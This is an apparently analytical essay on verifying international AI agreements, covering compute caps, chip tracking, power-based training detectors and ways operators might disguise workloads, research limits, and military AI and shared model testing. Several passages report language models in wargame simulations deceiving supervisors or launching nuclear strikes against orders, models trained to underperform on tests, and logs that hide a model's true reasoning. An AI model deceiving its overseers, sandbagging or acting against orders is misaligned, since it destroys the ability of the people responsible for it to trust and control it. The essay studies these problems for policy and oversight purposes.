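Developers need algorithms, data and compute, the processing that trains or runs a model. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, but compute comes from physical chips that only a few companies can make. A large training run needs many of these chips, in buildings with power and cooling.

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. A common AI chip, Nvidia's H100, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations that lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, therefore needs

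5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips.

At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site draws roughly 200 megawatts. The table compares the site with two smaller amounts of compute.

| Operations | Chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 100 days | 200 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 100 days | 4 megawatts |
| 10²¹ | 8 | Under 4 days | 11 kilowatts |

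A satellite can easily see the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines of a 200-megawatt site, but not what the chips are doing. It could not find a group of eight chips. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks, would fit inside an ordinary data centre.

Better algorithms shift the boundary between these cases, because developers can get the same result with less compute. If the compute required fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 145,000 chips today would take about 2,900 in three and a half years. A fixed cap would therefore allow increasingly capable models. To keep capabilities constant, governments would have to lower the cap until it covered sites that satellites cannot identify.

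A cap on compute is therefore likely to work best in its first few years. If two governments spend those years arguing over terms, as patient rivals do in Fearon's model, they could end up with a limit that is much harder to check.

### Counting chips and accounting for their time

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how two hostile, well-resourced governments could find each other's AI chips. The simplest check, which could start immediately, is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. New chips could instead report their own location, which a verifier could check by timing their replies to servers around the world. Foreign inspectors would then not need to enter the building, but the chips would need better protection against tampering.

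Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. A government can hide a building more easily than a large purchase from one of the few chipmakers. The method works less well for chips sold before tracking began and for smuggled chips.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are used for. One method is to account for the chips' time. The operator keeps a register of all the work, inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, and the operator then shows that the unexplained time is too short for a banned run. At the speed used above, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. If inspectors can confirm how 80% of those were used, 4.8 million remain unexplained, which is too few for a run of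 that size.

But five such data centres would have 24 million unexplained chip-hours between them, enough for three banned runs. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so inspectors may need to watch fairly small data centres and add up the unexplained chip-hours across them.

To confirm an entry in the register, inspectors could rerun part of the work and check whether they get the same result. This requires the operator's code and data, so the two governments would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to achieve. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, also relies on a shared facility and combines it with special-purpose monitoring hardware in each country's data centres.

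Another method needs no access to code. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore put the chips into groups of perhaps 128 and allow only a slow connection between groups, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for efficient training. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would still have to visit the site.

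The survey concludes that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, if they were willing to allow enough access. Most methods that would reduce the need for access require years of development. This is awkward for rivals, because the checks that are ready now are mostly the ones that reveal the most to the other side.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six ways, or "layers", to check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence even if the others failed. The table gives their view of what each layer observes and how ready it was in July 2025. The third column is an inference from what each layer would collect.

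| Layer | What it observes | What it might reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip's own log of its work | Models, data and code, if the protection fails | Serious unsolved security problems; some chips would need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The same, if the data leaves a secure system | Could fit existing chips, but needs new devices and trusted computers |
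| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signals, checked against repeats of declared work | Little from the sensors alone, but code and data from the repeats | Could fit existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Whatever staff know, unless rules narrow it | Nearly ready, but effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | What staff say when inspectors question them | The same | Nearly ready, but effectiveness unclear |
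| National intelligence | What spies, hackers and intercepts find | Anything, since the other side has no control | Already in use, but effectiveness unclear |

No layer is reliable yet, so the case for verification depends on combining them. Suppose three checks would catch a violation with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss a violation is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the chance of catching one is 79%. But if the other two checks also miss every violation that the best check misses, the chance of catching one is only 50%.

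Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as "largely independent". The layers use different methods, so a flaw in a chip would not stop an employee from talking, but some could still fail for the same reason. The first three work only on chips that inspectors know about, and the other three are much weaker if only a few loyal people know about a violation. In the example, if 30% of violations happen at secret sites where none of its three checks works, the chance of catching a violation falls from 79% to 55%.

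Larger secret projects are easier to detect. A project with 145,000 chips would need builders, engineers and a power supply, any of which could expose it. One with 2,900 chips would need far fewer people. But even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme kept its scale secret for about fifteen years, and a large training run takes only months.

A state might also refuse to cooperate with inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as itself a violation. That would give each side a reason to cooperate, but other states can draw the wrong conclusion from a refusal, as they did with Iraq.

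### Prototypes and tests up to late 2026

The clearest progress has been in sensors. Training and inference use electricity in different patterns, so a sensor clamped to a power cable may be able to tell them apart without access to any code. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that earlier studies identified training with 97% accuracy from a chip's electric current and 98% accuracy from the chip's own readings. Both methods were less accurate against some attempts to disguise the workload.

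Kimpson tried a different approach on a single Nvidia H200 chip, using a monitor that learned what permitted work looked like and then raised an alarm at anything else. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These are good results for a laboratory test, but at one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a site with a monitor on each of its 145,000 chips would have about 16,500 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a real training run would affect many chips at once, but the test used only one chip, so how well that would work is unknown. The monitor can also fail undetected if the operator corrupts the recording of permitted work that it learns from. Inspectors would therefore need more access at the start to supervise that recording closely.

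A meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for detecting training from the regular rise and fall in power as thousands of chips compute and then exchange results. The method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute reading. At that rate one meter would give about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would do better to combine readings over a longer period.

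The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested failed at least 87% of the time over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, it also required 93–267% more compute. A rule can be useful without making cheating impossible, because a violator who needs two or three times as many chips is easier to find. But the power readings came from a simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. The test needs to be repeated in a real data centre before anyone bases a treaty on these figures.

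Engineers are also building verification equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that records network traffic on a rack of H200 chips and repeats some of the chips' work to check it. Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results, including failures. Lucid's testbed is more useful as evidence because the builders do not control the test. Amodo's description comes from the builders and gives no results for either project.

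Other designs are for governments that suspect each other's chips of containing hidden functions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record everything entering and leaving a group of chips, without a processor that both sides have to trust. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* has a similar aim and would fit the equipment to existing chips. Both designs exist only on paper. A forum version of Cankaya's draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, does not cover undeclared data centres, which it considers more a political problem than a technical one.

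### Limits on research

If better algorithms keep weakening a cap on compute, governments might want to restrict research on algorithms too. Aaron Scher and others included both limits in a 2025 draft treaty meant to prevent the early creation of AI far more capable than people. Under the draft, governments would locate and monitor a large share of the world's AI chips. Developers could keep running existing models but not conduct large training runs or research likely to advance the frontier.

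*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check compliance with limits on AI research. Eight, such as whistleblower programmes, search warrants and sting operations, are for finding secret projects. Twelve, such as resident auditors and automated code reviews, apply to organisations that have declared themselves. Five check what known chips are doing, and three try to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher notes that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense, because they prevent violations or educate people rather than collect evidence.

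Limits on research into new methods would be much harder to verify than limits on large training runs. According to a study Scher cites, developers created about half of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

Two things limit what a small secret project could achieve. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. Probably only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and a government could interview or watch many of them. A violator that developed a method in secret might then need to use it in a large, monitored data centre, where inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code.

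The second of these limits may not last. If AI systems take over most AI research, a secret project will need chips but few people, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher considers unknown data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify such restrictions.

Checks on research would also reveal more than checks on chips. A power meter might show when a company is training a model, but an auditor inside the company, or software on its employees' computers, could expose the methods that make its models better than its competitors'. Scher suggests automated reviews that report only violations. The company would still have to trust the system, and the other government would have to trust that the company had given the system all its code. Two rivals are therefore much more likely to accept a cap on large training runs than a ban on research.

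### How a limit would end

States are more likely to agree to a limit if they know how they can withdraw from it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. Most set out only how a member could withdraw.

Finke considers an agreement to cap training compute, signed by NATO members and China but not by some countries with weaker AI industries. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it, including preparations for misuse and for AI that escapes human control. If the members still disagreed after five years, they could extend the cap for two more or let it end. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

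Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started to catch up, members would have time to respond. Without such a country, Finke would prefer no right to withdraw at all. Third countries influenced the ends of the ABM and INF treaties, which gives some support to the concern about outsiders.

Four months' notice is rather short between two rivals. A country that had its chips ready could finish a 100-day run about seven months after giving notice. The other could do the same, so neither would necessarily fall behind, but both would have reason to keep chips and plans ready. A fixed end date has a similar effect. Finke warns that developers who expect a cap to end could spend its last years preparing to expand. This is a version of the last-round problem in repeated games. The possible extension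 helps by making the end less certain.

Finke also expects members to raise the cap in steps as they become better prepared. But if algorithms improve in the meantime, the same cap will allow more capable models each year. Members might have to lower the cap just to hold models to the original level of capability, and a treaty that only covers when to raise it would not help them do that.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

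In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article in *War on the Rocks*, points out that each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept, not on science. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

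Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between assurance and secrecy to computers. Records that prove a training run stayed below a limit may also show how fast a country can bring its chips into use and which data centres do military work. Daley adds that this problem may get worse as AI improves, because an analyst could combine harmless-looking records with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases to work out a rival's plans. A government also has to consider what the other side might later learn from stored records with better tools.

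So a better monitor does not always make agreement easier. If the inspected government fears what the monitor could reveal, it may hand over less data. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. In the test-ban debate, opponents could point out that a large underground cavity might muffle an explosion. The method was real, but people disagreed about whether anyone could use it in practice.

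Daley proposes monitoring that reveals only whether a state is complying and lets the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, though not against a hostile government. Daley also wants scientists from both sides to test the methods before their governments take fixed positions. The American–Soviet experiment of 1988 is a good precedent. But the seismologists who prepared the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty worked together for two decades, and AI is changing too fast to allow that much time.

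Some sceptics object that governments can count and cap missiles but not AI models. A trained model is a file, and someone who has it can make a thousand copies in an afternoon. Developers can also make an existing model more capable without retraining it, by letting it use more compute when it answers. The objection is correct about finished models, but it is weaker against limits on the chips that train and run them, because governments can count chips. A limit on training alone would miss the gains from using more compute to answer.

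Daley accepts this, and so proposes that the two countries declare large training runs in advance but remain free to carry them out. Declarations would reduce surprise. They are a much smaller commitment than a cap, but would need similar monitoring to catch undeclared runs. They would still be worth having if each government feared an unexpected advance more than it valued its own secrecy. If the leading country thought that a short lead would become permanent, it would have little reason to sign even this, however good the monitoring technology was.

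### What would be easier among allies

Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheating party is a powerful government with good spies and engineers. Allies could often relax this assumption. They might accept the security features in existing chips, because the main doubt about those features is whether they would withstand an attack by a state. They could check each other's computing work by rerunning it in a data centre that one of them already owned. A British inspector who learned where American military computing takes place would also be less dangerous to the United States than a Chinese one.

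Other parts of verification would be about as difficult between allies. Eight chips are just as hard to detect in a friendly country, algorithms improve at the same speed, and sensors that can't distinguish training from other work have the same limitation there. Companies in allied countries compete, so they would still want to protect their code. Allies may also check less carefully, as Japan did with Toshiba Machine.

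The largest difference arises if the technology is not good enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two alternatives, both with major drawbacks, for states that do not trust the monitoring of chips. They could show each other everything that runs on the chips, or switch the chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. Allies might be able to accept the first, since British officials have already tested unreleased American models. Rivals would probably find it too dangerous, so they would have to switch the chips off and lose the income from them.

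## Technical studies of military AI checks and shared model tests

Counting chips can help show whether a country is training a very large model, but not whether a drone may choose its own targets or whether a finished model could help someone make a biological weapon. Evidence on these last two questions has to come from software and how it behaves, and software is easier to change than hardware and often more secret.

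### Why a drone's hardware doesn't settle the question

Suppose two governments agree that a person must approve every attack by an armed drone, which is one possible reading of the Shenzhen understanding. An inspector who opens a drone will find a camera, a radio and a computer. The drone needs all three whether it waits for approval or attacks by itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Scharre and Lamberth for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, points out that a "smart" missile may look the same as a "dumb" one.

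Inspecting the software would help only briefly, because the owner could install a different version after the inspectors left. An army can update a whole fleet much faster than it can build new missiles. CNAS considers inspections a weak solution unless states find a way to prevent or detect such updates.

The rule is also hard to define. If a system proposes 300 targets an hour and one officer approves them all, the officer has 12 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao warned that an officer might simply accept the machine's recommendations, and the software could not show whether this was happening.

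CNAS finds that bans with a clear line, such as those on poison gas and blinding lasers, have usually lasted better than rules that allow a weapon but restrict its use. Limits on submarines and bombing failed in wartime partly for this reason. A rule requiring human approval belongs to the less successful group, since it allows drones but restricts how an army uses them. "No AI" would not be a clear line either, because people disagree about what counts as AI. The journal version, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), concludes that a ban on all military AI is unworkable, but that states could ban some uses if the rule was clear and they could check compliance.

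Governments have not agreed on which uses those should be. SIPRI describes a proposal in the UN talks that would ban autonomous weapons unable to comply with the laws of war and restrict all others, but states still disagree about which weapons belong in which group. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign group, counted over 70 states ready by August to negotiate from the draft text.

### Inspecting only part of a weapon

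In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) suggests a way to check a drone without reading all its code. A drone has separate subsystems for navigation, fuel, communications and releasing weapons. The owner would open the weapons subsystem to inspectors and could keep the others closed. Inspectors would assume that any closed subsystem might contain AI.

Inspectors would first check that the weapons subsystem contained no AI, and then trace where an order to fire could come from. The drone would pass if the order could come only from a human operator, through parts they had examined, and fail if it could come from a closed subsystem. A small program between the subsystems could let a navigation AI send coordinates but block any order to fire. Inspectors would then need to understand only that program and the parts it protected.

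This would reveal much less than a full inspection, but armies would have to design their drones for it. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the subsystems of current weapons may be too closely connected to separate, and that opening any of them makes cyberattacks easier. A rival that had studied the program controlling the order to fire might look for a way to block or fake the order.

Inspectors could instead look for specialised AI chips, a check that would reveal fewer secrets. But ordinary processors can also run AI, and may be good enough for a small drone. A chip permitted for steering the drone might also be able to choose targets. Mittelsteadt sees this check as a first pass to decide which systems need a closer look.

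Inspectors could detect later changes by recording a hash of the software, a short string of characters computed from its code. Changing even one line of code produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically work out the code from the hash. If an army updated 2,000 identical drones every month, inspectors would need to examine only 12 new versions a year, not 24,000 separate updates. They could then compare hashes to check that each drone was running an approved version.

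However, a changed hash does not show what changed, and an army might need an urgent update just before a war. CNAS warns that an alarm at that moment could lead other states to assume a violation. Mittelsteadt also suggests a device that would broadcast the hash at intervals, but broadcasting could reveal a drone's position in combat, so the device would work mainly in peacetime.

A sensor could also measure the radiation that a computer gives off as it runs and, once trained on the normal pattern, report anything unfamiliar. Mittelsteadt cites research that detected malicious software this way more than 99% of the time. Deliberate changes by the owner may be harder to detect, and power lines, jamming equipment or worn circuits could cause false alarms.

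The inspected state can know exactly what a hash contains, an advantage over human inspectors that Vaynman discusses in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. The state can confiscate an inspector's notes, but it cannot check what the inspector remembers. Using AI to read the code would probably not solve this problem. Vaynman expects secrecy about how the AI works to make states less sure what information it has collected.

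### Systems that advise commanders

Mittelsteadt's method is for machines that could fire a weapon. It is much less useful for AI that advises a commander, because that AI sends no firing order to a weapon. The risk there is that the commander will follow bad advice.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) concludes that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, but researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have no comparable measurement that experts would generally accept.

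Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which language models played national leaders. In one study, all five models tended to escalate, and most of them sometimes chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of 12 models, some deceived their supervisors or launched nuclear strikes against orders. These models are now old, and a simulation differs from a military command system, so the results cannot show how often a current system would do the same. But they are a reason not to assume a model will behave in a crisis as it did in tests.

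Fujimoto and Benz go further and argue that no arms control agreement would be realistically enforceable if states deployed such models. This is too broad, because a state could still count missiles or watch how ships behave, whatever software advised the other side's commanders. The argument is stronger for an agreement about the advice itself.

### What governments could check instead

Governments could write rules about things that are easier to observe than software. The table compares four kinds of rule.

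| What the rule covers | Example | Evidence for the other side | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and types of weapon | No small armed drones, whatever their software | Size, range and warheads | Civilian drones that an army could quickly arm |
| Conduct | Uncrewed ships keep their distance from other ships | Movements at sea | Command systems, and later changes to the software |
| Test procedures | Armies test weapons on agreed scenarios before using them | Test plans and perhaps demonstrations | Differences between the tested and deployed versions |
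| Records | Armies keep logs of who approved each attack | Logs handed over after an incident | False or missing entries |

Cold War treaties used the first approach by banning whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. A ban on a whole class makes cheating easier to see, but states have to give up weapons that neither side considers a problem. Small drones have been so useful in Ukraine that few armies would accept a complete ban on them.

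Rules on conduct seem more promising for rivals, because each side can watch the other's ships and aircraft without entering a base. The American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea worked this way. Under such rules, the two sides could use different software as long as their ships behaved as agreed. But a ship that follows the rules for years in peacetime might have different instructions for wartime.

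For test procedures, governments could start with a collection of realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons, introduced in *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Each army could explain how it would test a weapon for the same scenario, without describing the weapon itself. This could expose careless testing, though a government could describe a careful test and not carry it out.

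Records would matter most after an accident. If an autonomous weapon killed another country's soldiers, the country that owned the weapon would need to show that it had not ordered an attack. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI systems can fail in ways nobody can explain convincingly, and that the owner may be unable to promise the failure won't happen again.

An army could also give the other side a hash of its logs each day while keeping the logs secret. After an accident, it could release the relevant log for the other side to check against the earlier hash. A match would show that nobody had rewritten the log since the hash was shared, but not that the log was true when it was written. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system whose logs record perfect procedure while the model's reasoning is very different. A log of human approvals would be more useful than a model's explanation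 of its actions.

### Research that rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), identifies four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than oneself.
- It could reveal secrets about other technology, such as the weak points of a power grid.
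- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues judge two areas less difficult for rivals than the others. One is research on verification, such as how to prove the amount of compute a developer used. Verification mostly confirms claims a developer has already made, so research on it is unlikely to make models more capable. A rival could still hide a flaw in the code that would later let it fake compliance, but publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make this harder.

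The other is writing common procedures, for example for reporting incidents or deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. These can draw on what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. A government may try to write a standard that favours its own companies, but this is a familiar problem in trade.

Bucknall and colleagues rate shared infrastructure and shared testing as harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. Computers shared for safety research can also train dangerous models. Testers often use special techniques to get the best performance from a model, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own. Joint tests may also require access to unreleased models. But some tests are low-risk, such as those for false or biased answers, and Bucknall and colleagues do not recommend avoiding either area altogether.

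The ratings are expert judgements, and the study was not designed to compare benefits. Common procedures are safe partly because they contain little that either side doesn't already know. Research on verification is also much safer than verification itself. American and Chinese engineers could design a power meter together without either government agreeing to install it. Similarly, the joint nuclear experiment of 1988 came before the inspections it made possible.

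### Four levels of shared testing

Whether rivals can share tests of frontier models depends on what they share. The table separates four levels of cooperation. The last column is a judgement based on the security risks and what governments have done so far.

| Level | What each side learns | What could leak | Who could accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange methods | How the other side tests | Techniques that improve a model, or gaps in testing | Rivals, for general methods |
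| Run the same test at home and share results | How the other side's models score, if it is honest | Test questions and the abilities of secret models | Rivals for released models, mainly allies for secret ones |
| Let a third party test | An independent result | Anything the tester sees | Allies, and perhaps rivals for narrow tests |
| Give the other state access | How the model responds to the other state's own questions and attacks | Abilities, weaknesses and ways around safeguards | Allies, at least for unreleased models |

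The exchange that Bessent announced in November 2026 is at the lowest level. At the next level, shared results are easiest to trust when a developer has released the model for anyone to download, because the other side can repeat the test. With a secret model, a government could submit a weaker version or train the model to do badly on the test. A common test does little to expose such cheating, though it makes honest results easier to compare.

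A third party would need the trust of both governments, and the UN inspections in Iraq showed that a state may use neutral inspectors to spy. Companies are developing tools that let outsiders check a model without seeing everything in it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, thinks these tools are a useful start but unlikely to protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control.

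Britain and the United States have reached the highest level in their joint tests of unreleased models. The main advantage of this level is that testers can change their questions in response to what they find. This is also the main danger when the tester is a rival, because it would learn how to attack the model as well as how safe the model was.

### A shared test for dangerous biological knowledge

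The United States and China both have reason to stop terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon, so a test for this danger seems a good subject for cooperation. But writing such a test requires knowing what makes a biological weapon hard to produce.

The governments could avoid most of this problem by exchanging only methods. They could discuss how to choose volunteers, how to compare people who use the model with people who don't, and how to keep graders from knowing which group an answer came from. They could try these methods on harmless laboratory tasks.

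The questions become a hazard when both sides want to run the same test at home. Good questions focus on the steps where an untrained person would fail, so they show which problems a weapon-maker has to solve. The answer key is more dangerous because it may contain the solutions. Bucknall and colleagues add that a test can guide someone trying to build a dangerous model, since the score shows whether each change has brought them closer.

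The two governments could keep their dangerous questions secret and share only a harmless set. Suppose both models score 80% on the harmless questions, but on their own governments' secret questions the American model scores 60% and the Chinese model 30%. The Chinese model may be less dangerous, or the Chinese questions may be harder, and neither side could tell which without seeing the other's questions. Sharing only harmless questions is therefore safer, but the governments learn less about how dangerous each other's models are.

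A third party could hold both countries' test questions, give them to both models in a secure facility, and report only whether each model passed an agreed threshold. Bucknall and colleagues report early evidence that such facilities can keep test questions private. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides could protect its methods but release its conclusions and how uncertain they are. However, because the third party would hold both sets of questions, a single leak would expose both.

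Even a pass-or-fail result can reveal too much if a developer can repeat the test. The developer could submit ten versions of a model, each trained on different biological data, and find out which data made the model most dangerous. The third party would need to limit how many versions each developer could submit.

If each government could question the other's model directly, secrets could leak both ways. The host could record the questions and learn from them what the visiting experts knew about biological weapons. The visitors might get dangerous answers, particularly if the host had turned off the model's safeguards for the test. The British and American institutes accepted some of this risk when they jointly tested models on biological research. The risk would be much greater between two rivals that suspected each other of secret weapons work. They would probably have to settle for exchanging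 methods and results on harmless questions, and perhaps a third-party test later.

### Rules that states want to keep anyway

Weak verification matters less if neither side would gain by breaking the rule. Bucknall and colleagues report that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation. An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, so the United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons. It did not need to inspect them, because the Soviet Union also wanted to avoid accidents.

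Human control of nuclear weapons is partly a rule of this kind. In September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might want its enemy to keep people in control, even people it does not trust, because a fully automated system could be worse.

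A ban on drones that choose their own targets, by contrast, needs strong verification, and the available methods are weak. Such drones can keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio links, so a state that secretly broke the ban could gain a large advantage.

A rule that holds without inspections can stop holding as war becomes more likely. In an invented example, a rule requires states to keep a person in control of air defence systems. Automating a system adds an expected harm of 5 from accidents but would bring a benefit of 20 in a war, because it reacts faster. If the chance of war is 10%, the expected benefit is only 2, so the state is better off keeping a person in control. At 40%, the expected benefit is 8, and the state would rather automate. The rule holds without inspections until the chance of war passes 25%, so it may fail during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

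CNAS argues that fear of retaliation in kind, not legal obligation, restrains armies at war. Germany murdered civilians with poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it against enemies that could retaliate with gas. Retaliation is harder to rely on for a rule about software, because soldiers attacked by a drone may not know whether a person approved the attack, whereas they would know if they had been attacked with gas.

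Shared tests have a similar problem. A government that wants to keep dangerous biological knowledge from terrorists has good reason to test its own models honestly, and may be willing to report the results to a rival. But if a high score forced it to withdraw its best model, it would have a reason to choose harder questions or test a weaker version.
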